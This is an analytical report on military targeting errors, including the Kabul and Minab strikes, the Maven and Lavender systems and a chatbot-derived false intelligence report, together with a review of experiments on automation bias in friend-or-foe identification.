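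Said considered it reasonable to watch the car. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly linked to that house and that car. Later events fit this view. The next day someone fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the suspected compound, and *Times* journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. Once the watchers had chosen the wrong car, even accurate intelligence could mislead them. At about 11:20, for example, men unloaded bags and jugs from Ahmadi's car, and around the same time US forces received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies.

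McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but that his forces had lacked the "luxury of time" to study the target's normal pattern of life. Eight hours may be too short to learn who is driving a car, even if it is long enough to see where the car goes. Waiting was also risky, since a car bomb could have reached the airport within minutes, and officers were worried about losing the car. However, one witness told the investigators that, based on new intelligence received before the strike, the attack was no longer expected until the next day.

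The watchers had at least one lead that might have saved Ahmadi. He spent several hours at a compound that contained the office of his employer, Nutrition and Education International. McKenzie's wording suggests that the military learned this only after the strike. Checking who used the building would have independently tested the theory that its visitors were bombers.

Communication was poor here too. The teams operating the drones could give the strike cell context only through secure chat, as the Florida analysts had done in 2010. A CIA drone was also following the car, and its video showed children, possibly inside the car, moments before the missile hit. Khan does not say whether anyone tried to warn the strike cell, and a warning at that point might have come too late.

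### What video from above can show

Video is good at showing where a vehicle is, which way it is going and how far it is from friendly troops. In Uruzgan this information was a reason not to attack. According to one of McHale's investigators, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the village when the gunship's crew first saw them and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. But Colonel Gus Benton, a senior Special Forces commander who pressed Kandahar for a strike, looked at the same video and thought they were getting closer. He missed an icon in the corner of the picture that showed their direction.

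Video is much worse at showing who people are. Before sunrise, the Predator's crew were watching infrared images taken from more than two miles up. The Florida analysts noticed the children, but at 07:38 they counted 21 men and no women. A surviving passenger said that both men and women had got out to pray. The analysts also agreed with the crew that some passengers had rifles. Passing on everything the analysts wrote would have given the ground commander better information, but some of it would still have been wrong.

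What the camera does not show is also hard to interpret. The Predator's crew saw few weapons and supposed the men had hidden the rest in their clothes or left them in the vehicles. In Kabul, the strike cell saw two men and no children and believed the area was clear. But not seeing something on camera, like not receiving an IFF reply, proves little when there is another likely reason for it. The Kabul camera was looking into a walled yard beside a house, where people could have been out of view.

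People watching live video can miss what it shows. A child was visible in the yard two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed until investigators reviewed the footage, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that Said acknowledged having weeks to study material that the strike cell had to absorb in hours.

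People misread the video after the strike as well. Witnesses took a large fireball as proof that the car had contained explosives, but later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

### Honest mistakes or accepted practice

In the Kabul strike, Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and he called it an "honest mistake". He described the cause as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The Pentagon punished nobody. McKenzie likewise said the strike team had honestly believed they were preventing an attack.

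The evidence supports this account of what people believed when they fired, but the military's later public statements were less candid. Within three hours, analysts had concluded from the footage that the missile had killed three children, and an officer told two senior commanders. Later that day Central Command said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, though it was assessing the possibility. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous".

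Said recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information between the strike cell and its supporting teams, and a better assessment of whether civilians are present. These recommendations covered only urgent defensive strikes in cities. In 2022 the Pentagon announced a wider plan that included training on cognitive bias and dedicated civilian-protection staff, but it later cut those staff.

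Assigning someone to argue that the target is innocent could help counter confirmation bias. That person would probably also need to be able to speak directly to whoever authorises the attack. In Uruzgan, the lead analyst and the lawyer both argued against the prevailing view without being asked to, but neither could speak to the ground commander.

Critics think honest mistakes of this kind result from how the military normally works. The Intercept (2021) wrote that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". Hina Shamsi, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who represents the Kabul victims' families, asked how many other people the military had killed unjustly because of the same bias.

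Holder makes the most detailed case, using the Uruzgan transcript. The American rules allowed an attack in self-defence against an "imminent" threat, which they defined as not necessarily immediate. The team could therefore treat vehicles that had been driving away for hours as a threat, as long as the vehicles might turn back. In Holder's reading, the crew and the controller worked through the conditions for a lawful strike one by one, looking for weapons, discounting the presence of children and describing the route as flanking. None of them said in the recorded exchanges that the passengers might be civilians.

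Holder admits that one case cannot show how common this is, and few comparable transcripts are public. The reprimands also show that commanders did not accept everything that happened. But McHale mainly criticized bad reporting and poor supervision. He faulted the drone crew for altering the reports of children, yet in his report he called the controller, who had argued that a 12-year-old could be a combatant, "the most mature voice on the radio".

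## The Minab school strike of 2026 and AI-assisted target lists

On 28 February 2026, the United States struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The mistake was in a target file that had been out of date for about ten years, whereas the drone crews over Uruzgan and Kabul had misread people they were watching live.

Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. No other American targeting error this century has killed as many children. The Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), counts 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26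 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. Of the 120 pupils in EFE's count, 73 were boys, although many news reports call it a girls' school.

Accounts differ on the time between the strikes. Witnesses told the news site Drop Site News that the explosions came in quick succession, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* reports a 40-minute gap between two strikes. In that time, someone who saw the result of the first strike might have called off the second. The witnesses' account is probably more accurate because they were at the scene, and it leaves almost no time to intervene.

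### How a school stayed on file as a military site

Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school and the base had once shared a compound. The Los Angeles Times and Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of a July CNN report, describe images and records that show how the site changed.

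| Date | What the images or records showed |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base were in one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance |
| By 2017 | The walls and entrances between the two sites appeared complete |
| 2018 | The school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground |
| 2019 | An American analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them in a separate system |
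| December 2025 | Dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard |
| February 2026 | The US target record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

These pictures showed who used the building much more clearly than the night video over Uruzgan showed who was in the trucks. Some were sold commercially, and there were years to study them without time pressure. A recent picture of the yard would have been an independent check on the old classification, and would probably have led to the school's removal from the list.

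The analyst's 2019 note could have done the same, but the analyst had entered it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, and it never reached the commanders. Nobody had to withhold it, unlike in Uruzgan, where a drone pilot heard an analyst's doubts and did not pass them on.

The official target data come from the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and depends largely on analysts typing in updates. The Pentagon is replacing it with an AI-based platform called MARS, but the changeover is years late. According to Antena 3, CNN's sources said both databases carried clear warnings to update the Iranian records before relying on them. A senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the strike list.

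Three people familiar with the process told CNN that senior commanders gave that approval without having the records rechecked. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes another remark from the CNN report, that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened" because the information was so obviously old.

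If CNN's account is right, the approval process flagged a doubtful record to a person with the authority to stop the attack. The Patriot crews in 2003 had no such warning, because their computer showed them a wrong label with no sign of doubt. But someone who is warned that a file is old still doesn't know what has changed. The commanders knew that many records needed checking, but nothing published so far suggests they knew that this one concerned a school. It is also unclear whether they approved such targets one at a time or in batches.

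Analysts had been rushing to update thousands of records before the war. They started with mobile targets and the greatest threats to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and finished most of those. They left fixed sites until last because those do not move. As a result, many records on the strike list were more than ten years old, including the one for the base beside the school.

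The order made sense for aiming, since a building's coordinates stay correct even if its use changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that one military building in 100 passes into civilian use each year. About 10 of every 1,000 year-old records would then be wrong, and about 96 of every 1,000 ten-year-old records. A missile aimed at any of those buildings would still hit the recorded coordinates, so someone who checked only the coordinates would find no mistake.

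The rush was partly ordered from above. One of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon was pressing everyone to move faster and that Central Command's leaders did not resist. The shortage of people predated the rush. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

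### What Maven did, and what its users expected

Project Maven began as an effort to analyse drone video with software. The Maven Smart System that Central Command used in 2026 is a much broader decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs into a single view, and staff use it for tasks from choosing targets to directing operations. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day.

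Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews normally all handle a target before a launch, in what the military calls the "kill chain". Involving so many people gives little protection if they all take the target's classification from the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guards can judge whether the law allows an attack on such a building, but this does not check whether the record is correct.

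Before Maven, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation's aims. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this to several minutes. That figure is for preparing lists and does not measure how long anyone spent checking the school.

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but staff had prepared the lists before the war began, so dividing the day by the number of targets does not show how long operators spent reviewing each one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. He may well be right, but he gave no figure and was speaking about these systems in general.

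The officials complained more specifically that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of what such tools do often differs from the contract.

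This resembles automation bias. The missing warning was as hard to interpret as a missing IFF reply. If Maven did not check for outdated records, the lack of a warning about Minab was not evidence that its record was current.

Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Bloomberg reported that staff trusted software to raise an alarm, while CNN reported that databases did raise one and commanders went ahead. Both can be true if the warnings reached the officers who approved the list but did not appear on the screens of the people working in Maven. Alternatively, different people may have made different mistakes. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to commanders, software or the defense secretary, and Palantir has a commercial interest in its denial.

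In both accounts, the file contained the false classification before Maven processed it. No public evidence shows that the software mistook a school for a base. Larry Lewis, the analyst who found much faith in human control at the United Nations, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

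### The reviewers who were not asked

Central Command once had a ten-person team whose job was to reduce harm to civilians. The Biden administration had built up such teams after the 2021 Kabul strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team shrank to one person. About 200 people across the military had worked on the mission, according to ProPublica figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg's sources said fewer than 20 remained. Central Command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

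Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. They could include a map of the civilian surroundings, an estimate of who was likely to be present, and safer ways to carry out the strike. The officials in the inquiry blamed the staff cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning, which would have kept even a fully staffed team from helping.

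The officials did not know whether the review would have saved the school. The school operated openly, and a map of civilian buildings around the base would probably have shown it. Mapping would also have differed from the other checks, because it starts with who lives and works near a target, not with the target's classification. But ten people could not have looked closely at thousands of targets in a few weeks, so they would have had to choose which ones to examine. A base with an old file and a densely used plot beside it should have ranked high, though that is easier to see now.

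### What the military learned afterwards

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it, and on 14 July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the explosion to an American attack. Yeniçağ reports that he also told Congress the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, but satellite images do not support that description, since they show a separately walled school.

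After a strike, the military carries out a battle damage assessment. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article citing CNN, reports that staff finished the first two stages for the Minab strike within a week. Those stages cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target and damaged it. A strike on the wrong building can pass these checks, because the missile may have gone exactly where the planners sent it.

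The next stage is a wider review, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency, of everything known about the event. Commanders had not ordered it by early July. One source told CNN that the review could not run alongside an independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when an agency assessment undercut Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

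The independent investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. Central Command let only a few officers see the information from the interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it. If the same fault affected other old records, this secrecy left more people at risk. Lewis thinks checking the results of an operation matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision, because without those checks nobody can tell if the tools are making things better or worse.

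The full report is still secret. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold it until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defense bill would both force the Pentagon to release the report to Congress, and negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

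In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission considered this worse than negligence and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. That standard is lower than the one a criminal court would apply, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's report. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN's account matters here because a commander who knows that a file needs checking and approves it anyway is in a worse position than one who has no reason to doubt it.

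Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. Lewis had complained that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. The new functions appear to be such features, added after the strike.

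Software that checked the target could have saved the school only if it had searched recent images, public maps or the analyst's 2019 note, and someone had acted on the result. In the official database alone, it would have found only an old date, which the database already flagged. An operator would find it much harder to dismiss a specific message that the building appears to be a school than a general warning that the record is old, particularly if hundreds of other targets had the same warning.

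### Lavender

The best-known earlier dispute over AI and target lists concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Lavender marked suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, rather than buildings, as possible targets. Keating cites the magazine's findings that military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, and that there was evidence of errors as much as 10 percent of the time. One of the magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

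The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The magazine relied on unnamed intelligence officers, so outsiders cannot easily test their claims. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. In northern Iraq in 1994, practice had moved far from the rules without anyone announcing a change.

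According to +972, the 10 percent figure comes from a manual check of a sample of the people Lavender had marked, so about one in ten marked people was marked wrongly. If a system misjudged 10 percent of the whole population, a far larger share of its marks would be wrong, because fighters are rare in the population, just as hostile aircraft are usually rare among radar tracks.

The 20 seconds have drawn more attention than the check itself, though the check may matter more. Checking that a target is a man can catch only the mistakes in which the system marked a woman. If 100 of 1,000 people are wrongly marked and nearly all of them are men, nearly all 100 will pass, however long the officer looks. More time helps only if the reviewer has other information to look at. At Minab, a recent satellite picture might have raised a doubt within 20 seconds, while an hour with the old record would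 not have.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear components circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In this case the information was new but had been wrong from the start.

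Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more detail on CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

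The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in that format. In Uruzgan, the doubt about a "possible rifle" disappeared as the report passed through several people, whereas here a single analyst with a chatbot could turn a guess into an official-looking document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the sources.

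Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They found out how the analyst had produced it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

People caught this mistake, which is rare among these episodes. They did so by checking the material behind the finished report, and nobody at Central Command seems to have done the same for the Minab file. What prompted the check is not public, so it could have been a routine safeguard or luck. They also had more room for error than a missile crew. Boarding a ship is dangerous, and this boarding could have led to a clash with China, but a search would have shown what was in the hold.

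One source said the episode was not the only one of its kind. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts used to the tools may trust them too readily. Different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it. A person familiar with military policy said the use of AI in targeting is increasing, but there are still no clear guidelines to ensure that a human in the decision process will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

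## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong identification

The cases described so far went wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often a reviewer catches a mistake. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer every time, can count good decisions as well as bad ones, and can compare how people do with and without a machine's help. But nobody is in danger, and the participants are seldom trained crews.

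### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 558 people through a simulated drone mission, with 135 students in one experiment and 423 American adults recruited online in a second.

Each person visited 12 destinations. At each one, the person saw eight grey aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the person answered, a robot gave its opinion. The person could keep or change the answer, heard from the robot again, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

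Before the task, the researchers showed all participants images of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and urged them to take the task seriously. The robot told them it could make mistakes. In fact, it could not interpret the pictures, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
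| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answer right when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall from about 70 percent right to about 50 percent. The lower figure covers only the trials on which the robot disagreed with the participant. People nearly always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so their final accuracy over all 12 trials works out at about 63 percent for the students and 53 percent for the online group. The worthless advice therefore lowered their accuracy by roughly 9 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

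The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Some students had a life-sized humanoid in the room and others saw it projected on a screen, and both versions were equally persuasive. In the online experiment, people deferred to an animated humanoid 67.9 percent of the time, to a talking machine 68.9 percent, and to the same machine showing only text during the task 65.1 percent. A weapon operator usually sees a label on a screen, which is closest to the text version.

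When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its agreement made people feel that wrong answers had been checked. Apparent confirmation had the same effect on the Patriot operators in April 2003.

The participants' deference was partly reasonable. When two independent judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to back the one who is right more often, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, since nobody told them whether any answer had been correct. They also could not check, because the marked picture was gone. Holbrook and colleagues therefore measured how readily people defer when they cannot look again. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in roughly that position, but a reviewer of the Minab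 file could have asked for a recent photograph.

The participants still used some judgment of their own. They were less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The researchers suggest making people think for a while before they hear a machine's advice. But their own participants had to commit to an answer first, and most still deferred to the machine.

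### Cadets, the public and what the percentages count

In a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave people advice they could check while deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public who were no older than 25 and had been to university.

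After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. On most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. The analysis of mistakes therefore uses only the five easier rounds, where people could classify the aircraft correctly by looking carefully.

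Wrong AI advice misled the public about 18 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 21 percent) and the cadets about 8 percent of the time (4 to 12 percent). These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives several other percentages that look comparable, but they seem to count different things.

| Figure in the paper | Public | Cadets | What it appears to count |
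|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, from the statistical model | 18.2% | 8.3% | Share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| "Automation bias" | 9.0% | 3.9% | The same kind of mistake, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 45.1% | 44.4% | Right AI advice followed by no change of answer, as a share of the same rounds |
| Switching, in the summary tables | 23% | 14% | Share of all rounds with advice on which people changed their answer |
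| Switching, in the text | 11.6% | 6.5% | Changes under one type of adviser, as a share of rounds with any adviser |

For the public, the switching figures in the text, 12.1 percent for AI advice and 11.1 percent for human advice, add up to the 23 percent in the table. The table's figures are the ones that show how often people changed their minds after advice.

The aversion figures are more problematic. They cover 718 of the public's 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, as the random design implies, 718 would be about 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice. It is hard to believe that people rejected so many correct recommendations. The count probably includes every round in which someone already had the right answer, received matching advice and kept that answer.

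Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures do not establish that, because they mix rejection with agreement, and it remains unclear how often either group rejected good advice. The researchers do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

The result for wrong advice is more robust, but the reason is uncertain. The researchers think military education and West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in May 2025, so the cadets had also had more opportunity to see AI give wrong answers confidently.

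The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent right, about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Cadets paid much more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was said to be. The researchers described some advisers as having undergone "extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the fully tested advisers, 8.5 percent against 4.6 percent on the text's lower scale. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to either group.

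Good training should teach operators to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. In this experiment, though, how the adviser was described had no bearing on whether its advice was right. An operator who gives a system the trust its test record warrants can still be misled when the system fails in conditions the tests did not cover.

The public sample came from a larger survey, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes in full. The survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants did the same aircraft task and changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice.

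How often people switched to the AI's answer depended partly on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent in the middle, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. But they counted every switch, including switches to the right answer, so the low rate among people with the most background could mean that they resisted bad advice, passed up good advice, or both. Background also explained very little of the variation in switching between people.

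People in that survey were most willing to follow a human analyst when the adviser was well trained. When the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI. They seem to have assumed that even an unfinished algorithm would be better than a novice analyst.

### Soldiers with an imperfect aid

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes an older experiment that came much closer to combat. Twelve American military police soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had five friendly targets and ten enemy ones, and only the camouflage pattern distinguished friend from enemy. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless a soldier hit it. The soldiers wore tinted goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, with 2 percent being close to dusk.

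On some runs the rifle had a simulated identification aid. The soldier pressed a switch and heard either "friend" three times or "unknown" through a headset. Like IFF, the aid could recognise friends but not enemies. A perfect version recognised all five friends, and a poor version recognised three and gave "unknown" for the other two. Before each run, Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

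| Friendly targets shot at, out of 60 | Clear goggles | Dim goggles | Darkest goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20 | 22 | 41 |
| Aid that recognised three friends in five | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Perfect aid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the poor aid cut mistaken shots overall from 83 to 38 out of 180, without slowing the soldiers or causing them to miss significantly more enemies.

The improvement came from the friends that the aid recognised. In each column, the poor aid failed to recognise 24 of the 60 friendly targets. No soldier shot more than two friends in a run with this aid, which is consistent with the soldiers sparing every target it identified as a friend. If they did, they shot 9, 12 and 17 of the 24 unrecognised friends, or 38, 50 and 71 percent. Without an aid, they had shot 33, 37 and 68 percent of all friends. The soldiers were therefore no better at sparing the friends that the aid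 missed than they had been at sparing friends without an aid. They were perhaps slightly worse, but with so few targets the small increase could be chance.

It was reasonable for the soldiers to become more willing to shoot. Before a soldier used the aid, the chance that a target was a friend was one in three. After the poor aid gave an "unknown", it was only one in six. A soldier who fired at every "unknown" would therefore have been right five times in six, and in the darkest goggles he could see little that might change his mind. The soldiers said they relied more on the aid and less on their eyes as the goggles got darker.

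Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested a different weakness, late information. They ran two experiments at a Canadian defence laboratory, each with 24 volunteers. In a modified computer game, the volunteers guarded a checkpoint while figures walked past one at a time. The volunteers could tell friends from enemies by weapon, uniform, posture and whether the rifle was aimed.

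In the first experiment, people shot more enemies and fewer friends when they had either a rifle-mounted IFF light or a hand-held map of friendly positions than when they had neither. The map also made them more willing to shoot in general, presumably because a figure with no friendly marker beside it looked like an enemy.

Then the researchers delayed the map by ten seconds. People shot significantly more friends, and telling them about the delay made no difference. Even people who knew the map was ten seconds old could not tell from that where a particular friend was now. The commanders who approved the strike list that included Minab had a similar problem with the warnings about old records.

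In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) gave students an aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in pictures of military terrain. The aid was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. According to Kogler, the students over-relied on it more often than they under-relied on it, even at the lowest accuracy, and were not especially sensitive to how reliable it was.

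People may not notice how an aid affects their performance. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* reports that how reliable an aid must be to improve results depends heavily on the task and on which result researchers measure. The same conditions had much less effect on people's trust in the aid and on how hard they felt they were working. An operator's impression that a system is helping is therefore weak evidence that it improves their results.

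### Why a very reliable machine is harder to correct

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Operators miss wrong labels partly because their attention drops. An operator who has checked hundreds of correct labels has learned to expect no errors and has had little practice at recognising one.

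Another reason would affect even a tireless operator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine identifies 1,000 objects and a reviewer, judging independently, has a 95 percent chance of judging each one correctly.

| | Machine wrong 100 times in 1,000 | Machine wrong once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer notices | 95 | 0.95 |
| Correct labels the reviewer wrongly doubts | 45 | 50 |
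| Share of the reviewer's doubts that are justified | 68% | 2% |

The reviewer's objections are usually right with the poor machine, but about 98 percent of them are false alarms with the good one, even though the reviewer's eyesight and judgment are the same. The good machine's errors are rare, which creates the same problem that rare hostile aircraft created for the radar operator in the first section. Colleagues will soon stop listening to the objections, and a sensible reviewer will start to doubt them too.

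The more reliable machine is still preferable. Even with no reviewer, only its one error would get through, whereas ten of the less reliable machine's 100 errors would get through if a reviewer stopped the other 90. But the reviewer contributes less when the machine is more reliable. A rare error is likely to pass unless the reviewer has evidence much stronger than a 95-percent judgment, such as a radio call from the aircraft itself.

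The experiments with random advice did not test how well people catch rare errors. Holbrook's robot and the advisers in the aircraft task were wrong about half the time, and Kogler's poor aid missed two friends in five, so participants had far more errors to find than the operator of a mature weapon system would. Planting simulated errors during routine work is one way to keep operators in practice, but it would have to preserve their trust in a system that is usually right.

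### Do students and volunteers tell us about trained crews?

Students using a mouse and online volunteers paid $4.50 may be poor stand-ins for a missile crew. Holbrook and colleagues largely accept this objection. They write that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

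Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. Their later comparison with the cadets weakens that defence, because the cadets were misled less than half as often as the public. We therefore can't assume that members of the armed forces would make errors at the public's rate.

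The cadets' rate can't be applied directly to operators in combat either. The cadets were volunteers from a single introductory course, 45 percent of those invited, who received a little course credit. They were future officers but not trained aircraft spotters, and they faced no enemy, no superior waiting for an answer and no consequences. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the work with sergeants, serving officers and people later in their careers. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment in the US military by Paul Lushenko, but it examined trust in AI rather than whether people catch its mistakes.

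Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies disagree about whether experts show automation bias when a system recommends one answer for them to accept or reject. Most of that evidence comes from civilian work such as medicine. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe research on modern AI workplaces as limited.

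Combat could make these errors more or less common. A crew might look harder for fear of killing a comrade, but an incoming missile would leave them less time to look. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress would increase people's trust in a machine, but they did not test this.

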